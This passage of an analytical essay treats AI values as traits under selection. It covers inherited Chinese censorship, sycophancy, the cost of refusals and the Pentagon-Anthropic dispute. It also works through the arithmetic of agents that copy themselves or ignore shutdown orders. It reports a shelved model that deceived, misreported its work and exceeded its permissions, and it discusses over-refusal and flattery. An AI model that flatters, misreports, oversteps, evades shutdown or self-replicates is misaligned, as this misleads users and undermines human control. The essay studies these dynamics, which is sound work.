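The censorship largely disappeared in distillation. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1, and these models censored at most 0.3% of the same questions. CTGT's finance experiment with a newer DeepSeek teacher had a similar result. But Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock answers as censorship, so a fluent answer that left out the government's critics would have counted as uncensored.

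They also tested how much ability a model loses when it is trained to censor. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model trained with all 30 censored 191 of 200 new questions on Taiwan. It scored 81.2% on a maths test, compared with 84.6% for the model trained without the censored answers, but scored slightly higher than that model on a harder maths contest and a science exam. The censorship spread to other Chinese topics, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Even so, a Chinese developer can apparently meet the legal requirement with little loss of the abilities that attract users abroad. Because separate training creates the censorship and those abilities, they are linked rather than pleiotropic.

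### Japanese models built on Qwen

Ito and Takaguchi measured how much of the censorship survives when companies outside China adapt the models. By July 2025 they had found 19 open Japanese models, from six companies, built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They tested four of the Qwen-based ones, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Llama. They asked the models 300 questions in Chinese about subversion, national security and separatism, taken from an official Chinese test set. They then searched the answers for phrases that signal refusal, such as "I cannot answer", or reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

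| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models, average | 40.7% |
| Nine Qwen models among them, average | 54.2% |
| Japanese derivatives, average | 11.7% |
| Derivatives A and B | 0% each |
| Derivative C | 11.0% |
| Derivative D | 35.7% |
| Four Llama models, average | 5.8% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 21.3% |

The Chinese models exceeded the Western ones by 34.9 percentage points, and the derivatives exceeded the Western ones by 5.9, so the derivatives kept about 17% of the excess on average. Only derivative C was close to that average. A and B lost the excess completely, while D kept over 60% of the typical Qwen model's excess.

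The 17% also depends on which models are compared. All four derivatives descend from Qwen, and they kept only 12% when measured against the average Qwen model. But one Llama model produced nearly all of the Western refusals, and without it the figure is 28%. The proper test would compare each derivative with its own parent, because the Qwen models themselves ranged from 29.7% to 67%. Ito and Takaguchi didn't do this or name the derivatives they tested.

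The counting method both undercounts and overcounts censorship. The researchers limited each answer to 100 tokens, so they would have missed any refusal that came later. They also missed answers that took Beijing's side without refusing, such as Derivative C's statement that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China, which contains none of the listed phrases. Some of the refusals they counted may have had little to do with China. One question asked how to use false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence, which a cautious American model might also refuse. When Naseh and colleagues tried an existing set of 1,156 questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83%, mostly because the requests were harmful in themselves.

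Ito and Takaguchi couldn't explain why two derivatives lost the censorship and two kept it, since all four had further pretraining on Japanese text. The version of the parent model each company started from may matter. Their list of Japanese models includes some built on Qwen's pretrained versions and others built on versions Alibaba had already trained as assistants. If refusals come mostly from assistant training, a company that starts from the pretrained version would inherit few of them.

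By a rough calculation, if 70% of new derivatives start from Chinese models and keep an excess of 5.9 points, the average refusal rate on these questions rises by about 4 points across all new derivatives, compared with about 24 if none of the excess were lost. Further adaptation would shrink the remaining excess, but developers keep returning to new Chinese releases, each of which has had to satisfy the regulator again. Ecologists call this source-sink dynamics, in which migrants from a place that favours a trait keep it present where it isn't favoured.

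### Guidance that outlasts refusals

Chinese rules produce refusals, but they can also produce answers that seem complete while carrying the state's information guidance. Colville and colleagues looked for this guidance in models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and some of them foreign firms that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it.

Hard propaganda repeats official slogans, while soft propaganda plays down criticism and puts it next to the government's reply. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the most popular base models, discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages and at first seemed almost uncensored, but it followed the official line on human rights in Tibet. Asked about China's international reputation, it listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered,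 so censorship seems to be increasing in the Qwen models themselves.

Abeja, a Japanese company with backing from Google and Nvidia and a grant from Japan's industry ministry, built its model on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations of abuse alongside Chinese denials. One answer described the model as Alibaba's work and as inclined to support the Chinese government's position. The model described the Senkaku Islands as controlled by Japan when a question used their Japanese name, but as Chinese since ancient times when the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

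The downloadable version of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking followed the Chinese government's line more closely than the version on the company's website. The website version could search the internet, and it gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions, it began an answer based on foreign sources and then replaced it with a refusal. When asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it listed the same study tour of southern Xinjiang first in all six attempts. The tour's organisers include a university that has worked with the Xinjiang authorities on publicity. So a company's hosted version can be less censored than its downloadable model on some questions, and a developer who uses the downloadable model without adding web search gets the more slanted version.

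The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslim users, on DeepSeek V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. When testers asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When they mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Zetrix's adaptation had apparently suppressed DeepSeek's answer without removing it, much as safety training can hide misalignment that reappears when a question has an unusual format.

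Some of the most popular edits don't address guidance at all. In early 2025 developers published abliterated versions of DeepSeek, believing this would end the state's influence, but tests still found guided answers in them. So the separation rate *r* is much lower for guidance than for refusals. Even refusals can return after they are removed. Colville and colleagues mention studies in which compressing an uncensored model brought the censorship back.

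The study is qualitative. The testers judged the answers by reading them, repeating a question three times when the first answer left doubt, and they give no rates comparable to Ito and Takaguchi's. They also had no matched set of Western models, so some of the soft propaganda they found may be ordinary blandness or reflect the sources available in a language. Some of the evidence about why the models answer as they do is weaker still. To expose Qwen3's reasoning, the testers wrote its opening themselves, including the claim that its training had taught it what to say about China. The model then listed rules such as avoiding criticism, but it may have been continuing their text rather than recalling real instructions. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence, paid for the report.

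Other governments can also make use of the censorship habits that models inherit. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 refused to discuss abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen, in language like the Chinese government's. In English it gave the facts, but in Arabic it called them unreliable. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. In these cases, adapting the model changed which topics it censored but didn't end the censorship.

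### What the censorship costs abroad

Some governments have restricted Chinese models, so far mostly because of concerns about data and security. In early 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot over its handling of personal data, and Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices. These measures affect DeepSeek's own service far more than the model parameters, which private developers can still download and rename. US officials were debating a response in July 2026, and Albergotti reports that one fear in the United States is that widespread use of the models would gradually move public opinion towards Beijing's view.

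Building on Chinese models can also deter customers and draw criticism. Cyril Gorlla of CTGT told Albergotti that financial firms and other regulated businesses hesitate to use models built on Chinese releases because they worry, for instance, about how such a model would describe risk in China's property market. Gorlla benefits from this hesitation because he sells models trained without Chinese teacher models. The coding tool Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5.

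These costs make *b* negative abroad, but apparently not by much. In a survey of 292 European AI users in the first half of 2025, 87% were willing to use Chinese models, and Qwen's share of derivatives has grown since. Many Chinese licences also allow a company to sell an adapted model without naming its parent, so customers may not know there is anything to penalise.

European law may discourage companies from removing the censorship. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially retrains or rebrands a model takes on the heavier duties of a provider. Colville and colleagues argue that this gives companies a reason to retrain as little as possible. They propose that the law instead require companies to disclose which model they built on.

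### American models and Chinese text

American models also learn from Chinese state media, so banning every Chinese model would not end Beijing's influence on chatbots. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million documents of such material in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive phrases from state media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

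To test whether state media changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2, which had seen little or none of it, on 6,400 news items that the Chinese state had scripted. The retrained model gave the more Beijing-friendly answer nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, it called China democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be more favourable to China's leaders and institutions about half the time. It was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These models are now old, and because closed companies reveal little about their training text, the comparison can't show how much of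 the gap comes from state media. A wider test in 37 countries found a similar pattern, with models more favourable to governments that restrict the press when the question was in the country's main language.

This influence can also reach models that aren't derived from Chinese ones, because separate companies collect much the same text. It complicates Ito and Takaguchi's comparison, because they questioned every model in Chinese, and Western models may already lean towards Beijing in that language.

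American models sometimes refuse political requests as well. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models from six companies, including DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for five freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so training on the world's text doesn't make the pattern unavoidable.

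## How a model's values affect who adopts it

Chinese regulators can keep a model off the market because of its political answers. Elsewhere, a model's values affect its spread mostly through the choices of the people who release it, use it, buy it and rate its answers. Each of these choices affects *b*, the direct effect of a value on fitness, and some raise it while others lower it.

### Whether the developer releases it

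Some of the strongest selection happens before release, because a model that is never released gains no customers. In late September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model deceived more than its predecessor in internal tests, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools when this could be unsafe. The press reports give no failure rates, so it is unclear how far the model fell short.

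The same model was better at finishing complex tasks, where earlier versions had tended to stop too soon. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains hard to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. This looks much like the hypothetical case of pleiotropy described earlier, in which training a model to persist also makes it readier to work around a permission it lacks. Persistence and this readiness don't always rise together, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it did release, stayed within its permissions better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

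Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* says that OpenAI is keeping the model underneath Astra and will use more reinforcement learning to turn it into later GPT-6 models. Shelving Astra stopped one version from gaining users, but that version's parameters may still have many descendants, which will inherit any value that came from pretraining and that the tests did not cover.

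Release tests select only against the behaviour they detect. Suppose half of a company's candidate models overstep their permissions, and testing stops 60% of those and 5% of the others. About 30% of the released models will overstep. If the company doesn't change its training, half of the next batch will overstep too, and testing will again bring the share down to 30%. The share keeps falling only if the company uses the failures to change how it trains, as OpenAI says it plans to do. Models that behave better when they recognise a test will also pass more often than they should, and OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits its results.

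For deception and overstepping, the developer's decision to hold back a model adds a large negative amount to *b*, but only above a threshold and only when tests detect the behaviour. Holding back a capable model also gives rivals time to win customers. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day news of the shelved model came out.

### Whether users come back to a model that flatters them

Flattery probably has the opposite effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

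Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the model to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who got the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment, 804 people each imagined they had written a real post from the same forum and rated a prepared answer to it, with very similar results.

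These figures probably overstate the advantage of flattery. The alternative was a model instructed to find fault with people, which few would enjoy, and people who say they would use a model again may not do so.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, about 2.4 times the average share for the other two. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

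The factor of 2.4 may not carry over to the market, because the three assistants were the same GPT-4o model with different instructions. Real users choose between products that also differ in ability, price and familiarity, and many of them never ask for personal advice. In the same project, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk with one of the assistants 12 times over three weeks. Those with the affirming assistant felt increasingly understood, but they were not significantly less likely to drop out than the others. Participants earned a bonus for finishing, however, so the dropout rate may not show what they would have done unpaid.

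The preference may also reverse when the user needs a correct answer. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment in which 100 people did a task with ChatGPT's help, half of them with a version built to agree with them even at the expense of accuracy. The people who used the flattering version trusted it less.

OpenAI ran into both reactions in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised almost anything users said, and users began posting absurd examples online. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within about four days. According to OpenAI, the small group of users who tried the update before launch had liked it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Flattery thus seems to help a model until it becomes conspicuous enough to embarrass the company. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it runs every copy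 of ChatGPT's models itself. The maker of an open-weight model could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

Four months later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less prone to flattery. So many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some users missed its warm manner, which isn't the same as flattery, but the episode shows that a model's personality can keep some users loyal when a more capable model is available.

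### What a refusal costs

Companies can't easily run experiments on refusals, since they would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose. But a model's answers vary, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, matched such cases in public logs of conversations with 15 models and checked whether the user sent another message.

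Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for precise estimates. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the estimates adjust for this. For Koala-13B, an older open model, the adjustment shrank the gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to 3.

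The penalty for refusing also depends on who is asking. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests. Among the GPT-3.5 users in the risky sample, 78% of non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. These users continued the conversation even though they were hardly satisfied.

Most conversations don't involve a refusal, so the average effect on whether users continue is much smaller than the effect of a single refusal. If a model refuses 2% of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance of continuing by 10 points, the average chance falls by only 0.2 points. If the model refuses a particular user 40% of the time, that user's chance falls by 4 points. This fits the pattern for uncensored models, which attract a committed minority while most people stay with the official versions.

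Kireyev's logs come from research platforms and older models, and don't show whether a refused user came back the next day or went to a competitor. He cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failure to make progress came shortly before about 45% of long-term departures. But those users may have been close to leaving anyway, and the failures weren't refusals on principle.

A refusal can also make a model look less capable than it is. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and developers advertise their models' rankings. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch, which found that ordinary answers won 36% of these contests and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. A buyer who relies on the rankings therefore penalises caution without having thought about it.

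Users also dislike a model that admits it can't answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with answers that were correct, false or missing. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate, but they were still more satisfied with them than with "I'm unable to answer that question." Adding a short explanation to the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when two of the 18 answers were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. Refusing also didn't lead people to rate the system's other answers as more accurate.

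Developers can keep refusals but make them less off-putting to users. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways to turn down a request and found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. A model that answers the harmless part of a request and declines the rest keeps most of its caution and loses fewer users. Kireyev's estimates for GPT-4 fell from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Better-worded refusals may explain part of this drop, though the users may also have changed.

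### Why companies change models

In the essay *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel says that developers choose models for their size, capabilities, speed and benchmark results. The essay gives no data, and surveys of business buyers only partly support this claim. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures asked 600 American IT decision-makers why they had moved to a new model. They could give several reasons, and 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% additional capabilities.

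The 46% for "security and safety", the top reason, is at best an upper limit on how many buyers cared about the model's values. The category combines how the model acts with the protection of a company's data, which depends on the provider's servers and contracts. Political slant and flattery weren't among the leading reasons, although a company might list a model that flatters its customers, or misreports its own work, under poor performance.

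In Menlo's smaller survey a year later, 11% of companies had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. Menlo concluded that performance drove switching more than price did. The firm has invested heavily in Anthropic, which gained customers in both surveys, so it had reason to stress quality over cost. The low rate of switching is probably more reliable than that conclusion. It matters for hitchhiking because a company that upgrades within one family takes on whatever values the provider has passed from the old model to the new one, without comparing them with other providers' values.

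Values may matter more to companies that use agents. An agent that deletes files or uses a password without permission is a security problem, and a buyer can see the damage even if nobody measured the tendency beforehand. For these companies, overstepping therefore probably lowers *b* and honest reporting probably raises it. No survey has separated these effects from general reliability, so their size is unknown.

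### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can be a much larger customer than any company, and it can punish a supplier in ways that a company can't. Anthropic's contract terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that the department insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The dispute put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

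When Anthropic refused to give way in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that Congress designed this power to counter sabotage by hostile foreign actors.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, though she left it free to choose another supplier. In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk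 label on Anthropic*). That decision rests on a broad reading of a different law on supply chains, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Anthropic therefore remains excluded from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Even so, Claude's capabilities gave the Pentagon a strong reason to keep using it. The Week's March article *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* describes Claude as so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. National Law Review reports that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and seeking its next model after declaring the company a security risk.

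Consumers seem to have rewarded Anthropic. In the days after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. OpenAI had just announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower recorded about four times as many removals of the ChatGPT app on 28 February as on the day before. But these figures cover a few days of intense publicity. They don't show how many new users stayed, or how many cared about weapons and surveillance and how many had simply seen Claude in the news.

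The dispute was entirely about Anthropic's contract terms and public statements, not the model's dispositions. A company can forbid a use that its model would carry out if asked. Such penalties would change models' values only if developers trained their models to match what the buyer wants, for example by making a military version that refuses less. China selects on values more directly by requiring models to censor, which favours models that do so there. Western restrictions on Chinese models have so far had more to do with data than with censorship.

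### How ratings become habits

Users' preferences can also change models without anyone switching. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores in reinforcement learning. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' scores is

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. If flattering answers win 55% of comparisons with answers that are otherwise equally good, their score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

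Cho and colleagues' analysis of safety assumed that training reaches the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. Under the same assumption, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(score difference/β), where β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. The table shows the result for a model that flattered in 20% of its answers before training.

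| Flattering answers win | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of comparisons | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% of comparisons | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% of comparisons | 27% | 94% | 99.9% |

When training pulls the model only weakly towards its starting point, a preference that would hardly move market share can turn an occasional habit into the normal one. Real training is messier, and developers add other rewards to hold such habits back. The table also assumes that the reward model captures the preference exactly.

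Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' ratings has probably already made models more flattering, although they didn't test this. The GPT-4o update supports their argument. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that ratings would also teach models to guess. On average, people rated an answer, whether true or false, almost two points higher than a refusal, but a true answer only about 0.75 points higher than a false one. A model trained on such ratings would score higher by answering than by refusing, whatever its chance of being right. Models already learn to guess from maths training in which "I don't know" never earns a point, and ratings would add to that pressure.

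There are only about ten makers of leading models, so luck mostly determines whether a value that gives a 2% commercial advantage spreads through market selection. But if all ten train on ratings from similar users, all ten models move in the same direction, even if no maker loses customers. In Price's equation for the population of models, this shift belongs to the transmission term. Developers can control it more easily than they can control the market, because they choose whose ratings to use and which behaviours to penalise.

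### Opposite signs and small effects

Most observed switching between models seems to follow capability, price and convenience. Developers who build on open-weight models moved from Mistral to Llama to Qwen as the leading open models changed, and the Pentagon kept using a model it had officially rejected. But nobody has regressed the market success of many models on capability, price and values together, as Lande and Arnold regressed the fitness of bugs on several traits. This would be hard because there are few independent model families and developers change price and behaviour in the same release. A reasonable rough guess is that values explain little of the switching, but no one can yet measure how much.

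A value's overall effect on fitness may also be small because large effects in different groups of customers cancel. Suppose each extra standard deviation of caution lowers relative fitness by 0.05 among consumers, who make up 70% of demand, and raises it by 0.10 among companies, which make up the other 30%. The overall effect is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.005, so caution looks neutral. If companies' share of demand grew to 60%, the overall effect would become +0.04 and caution would start to spread, even if no customer's preferences changed.

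Developers can also avoid the conflict by giving different customers different behaviour. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. When customers adopt such a model, they spread a rule about whom to refuse rather than a single level of caution, and each group judges only the part of the rule it sees.

A small effect that always points the same way can eventually outweigh larger ones that change direction. In the earlier example, a correlation with capability moved the average of a value by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. Suppose each wave of progress comes from a different developer, so that the correlation is as likely to be negative as positive. The changes then partly cancel, and their typical total after n generations is 0.15 × √n. A steady direct effect of 0.05 per generation adds up to 0.05 ×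 n, which matches that total after nine generations, at 0.45 standard deviations, and exceeds it from then on. A direct effect of only 0.02 would take about 56 generations to catch up, by which time developers will probably have changed their methods many times. Users' preference for agreement could last that long, because it doesn't depend on which company is ahead.

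## Agents that copy themselves or control resources

In every case so far, people have decided how many copies of a model run. Companies release models or hold them back, customers pay for them, and hobbyists download and edit them. An AI agent that earns money, manages a cloud account or can copy its own parameters could make some of these decisions itself. Its values would then directly affect the number of copies, even if no customer knew what those values were.

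An agent that spends all its income on running more copies of itself will grow faster than an equally able one that spends part of it on something else. An agent that evades shutdown will outlast one that stops when its operator tells it to. An agent that never copies itself will depend on people to copy it. In the selection formula, *b* then depends on what the agent does with its resources, as well as on what users, buyers and regulators like.

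### From a goal to more copies

An agent can end up copying itself even if its goal doesn't mention copying. Suppose a company tells an agent to run an online shop as profitably as it can. More computing power would help it answer customers and compare prices, so it spends some of the profit on renting servers and runs copies of itself there to work on the shop. The copies have the same parameters and instructions, so they pursue the same goal, earn more and rent more servers. The same thing could happen if the agent worked for a charity or sent spam.

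The first part of this argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds the argument weak, noting that chess programs have far outstripped the best human players and are no harder to control than before. But chess programs are a poor test of an argument about agents that can spend money and open accounts, because they can't acquire anything except a better position on the board.

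*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, including its parameters, code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. In one of its test scenarios, the agent has to balance a changing workload across running AI services. In another, an automatic process keeps scaling those services down to reclaim resources. An extra copy would help the agent do its assigned task, so it could have a reason to replicate even if it did not value replication for its own sake.

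Several things can interrupt the process. Many agents stop when they finish a task, so they have no use for more resources. A bank or cloud provider may refuse the agent's request, or the operator may notice the bill and shut it down. The copies may also behave differently from the original if somebody gives them new instructions.

### Motivations that cause their own selection

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a behavioural selection model, which sorts an AI's motivations by whether acting on them causes them to be selected. A motivation to earn money helps itself spread if the money pays for more copies with the same motivation. A preference for British spelling has no such effect, so it can spread only by luck or by hitchhiking. For many motivations, whether they cause their own selection depends on who decides how many copies run.

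| What the agent tends to do | Effect on copies if people decide | Effect on copies if its own income decides |
|---|---|---|
| Serve paying customers well | More | More |
| Gather money and computing power | Fewer, if people notice and object | More |
| Stop when its operator says so | More, where developers require it | Fewer |
| Spend on an unprofitable cause | Depends on who shares the cause | Fewer |
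| Use British spelling | No difference | No difference |

The *b* for readiness to stop changes sign between the two columns. It is positive when a developer tests for this value before release, but negative among agents that pay for their own servers. A population could therefore have this value for years because developers insisted on it, then begin to lose it when agents gained control of their own copying, even if no agent changed its behaviour.

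Selection also doesn't favor an agent that seeks copies for their own sake over one that seeks them to prove more theorems. Both gain copies at the same rate as long as both spend all their income on copies.

### Reinvesting everything or nine-tenths

Suppose two types of agent are equally capable, and each earns 5% a month on the resources it controls. Full reinvestors put all of this into more copies and grow by 5% a month. Spenders use a tenth of their income for other aims, such as helping people who can't pay, and grow by 4.5%. After n months, the number of full reinvestors for each spender has multiplied by

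(1.05 / 1.045)^n

If the two types start with equal shares, this ratio is 1.12 after two years, so the full reinvestors have 53% of the population. After twenty years the ratio is 3.14 and they have 76%. They reach 90% after about 38 years.

This is slow compared with most changes in AI. Over two years, ordinary changes in market share would hide a shift from 50% to 53%. The growth rate is also unrealistic over long periods. At 4.5% a month, even the spenders would grow about 39,000-fold in twenty years. If both types earned only 0.5% a month and the spenders still spent a tenth of it, the full reinvestors would need twenty years to reach 53%.

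A better capability can also make up for this spending. Spenders that earned 5.56% a month instead of 5% would grow as fast as the full reinvestors, because reinvesting nine-tenths of 5.56% gives growth of about 5%. So a value that uses up a tenth of an agent's income can still hitchhike on a capability that raises income by more than about 11%.

Resistance to shutdown could matter more than spending. Suppose both types start with half the population and reinvest everything, and each month people order 1% of all copies to stop. If one type obeys and the other ignores the order, the second will make up 56% of the population after two years and 92% after twenty. This assumes people do nothing else when they discover that one type ignores orders. A type that earned as much but never copied itself would fall from half the population to 24% in two years, unless its owners made the copies.

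The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He contrasted beings that spend resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as art, humour and friendship, with beings that spend only on what helps them multiply. He argued that under free competition the second kind could gradually eliminate the first, even while evolution kept producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation. He thought that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits help their bearers multiply. In the example, a tax on agents that reinvest everything would have this effect if it funded the spenders' other aims.

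The arithmetic supports Bostrom's conclusion about shares. While there is room to grow, the spenders' share falls but their number still rises. Once energy and chips run short, one group can grow only if another shrinks, and the spenders' number begins to fall.

An agent that cares about art can also reinvest everything now and spend later, once it is large. This is an instance of what AI safety researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with almost any values can adopt the strategies that gain the most resources. If the assumption holds, selection in the example acts against early spending, whatever the agent's final goals. Values that require early spending, such as helping a person who is ill today, would still be at a disadvantage.

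### When helping people pays

The spenders in the example lose ground because they get nothing in return. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, and Chaoyi Zhao work out when people's responses could reverse this. They adapt a mathematical model of how risk shapes inherited behaviour.

Their basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of a reference model. A self-directed instance puts all its resources into making more copies. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving people. People then reward some instances with extra resources, such as hardware or money, worth a fraction *B* of what an instance normally produces. They reward an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, because they sometimes mistake one for the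 other.

If an unrewarded self-directed instance leaves one copy on average, then on average

aligned instance: 1 − *c* + *sB*

self-directed instance: 1 + (1 − *s*)*B*

The aligned instance does at least as well if *sB* − (1 − *s*)*B* is at least *c*. Writing *r* for 2*s* − 1, which measures how much better people do than guessing, this becomes

*rB* ≥ *c*

When the condition holds, selection favours instances that always help. Suppose helping uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people identify helpers correctly 90% of the time, *r* is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5% of normal output. At 60% accuracy, *r* is 0.2 and the reward must be at least 50%. At 50% accuracy, people reward helpers and non-helpers equally, so no reward is large enough.

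Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help their relatives if the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Accurate rewards correspond to relatedness because they return the benefit to lineages that help.

General prosperity doesn't have this effect. If helpful AI makes people richer and they buy more computing power for every kind of AI, all lineages benefit, but only the helpful ones have used their own resources to help. The self-directed lineages therefore still grow faster.

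Ordinary commerce already meets the condition for services that customers can check. An agent that prepares a correct tax return gets paid for it, and earns more by working than by refusing. But customers pay for benefits to themselves, so an agent may get nothing for declining to overcharge a third party or for taking no more permissions than it needs. For such values, accuracy is low and the reward is close to zero.

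### Help as insurance against failure

Some helping behavior can survive in Lo and Zhao's model even if people don't reward it in normal times. Instances of one lineage share parameters and infrastructure, so a software fault, hardware shortage or coordinated shutdown can hit all of them at once. If people then prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping insures against such losses.

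Take the simplest case, in which people never make mistakes and the AI can't restore itself. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's instances that help, and *p* the chance of a general failure in each generation. After a failure, the size of the lineage is proportional to *f*. In a normal generation, its growth is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth, and the part that depends on *f* is

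*p* × ln(*f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *cf*)

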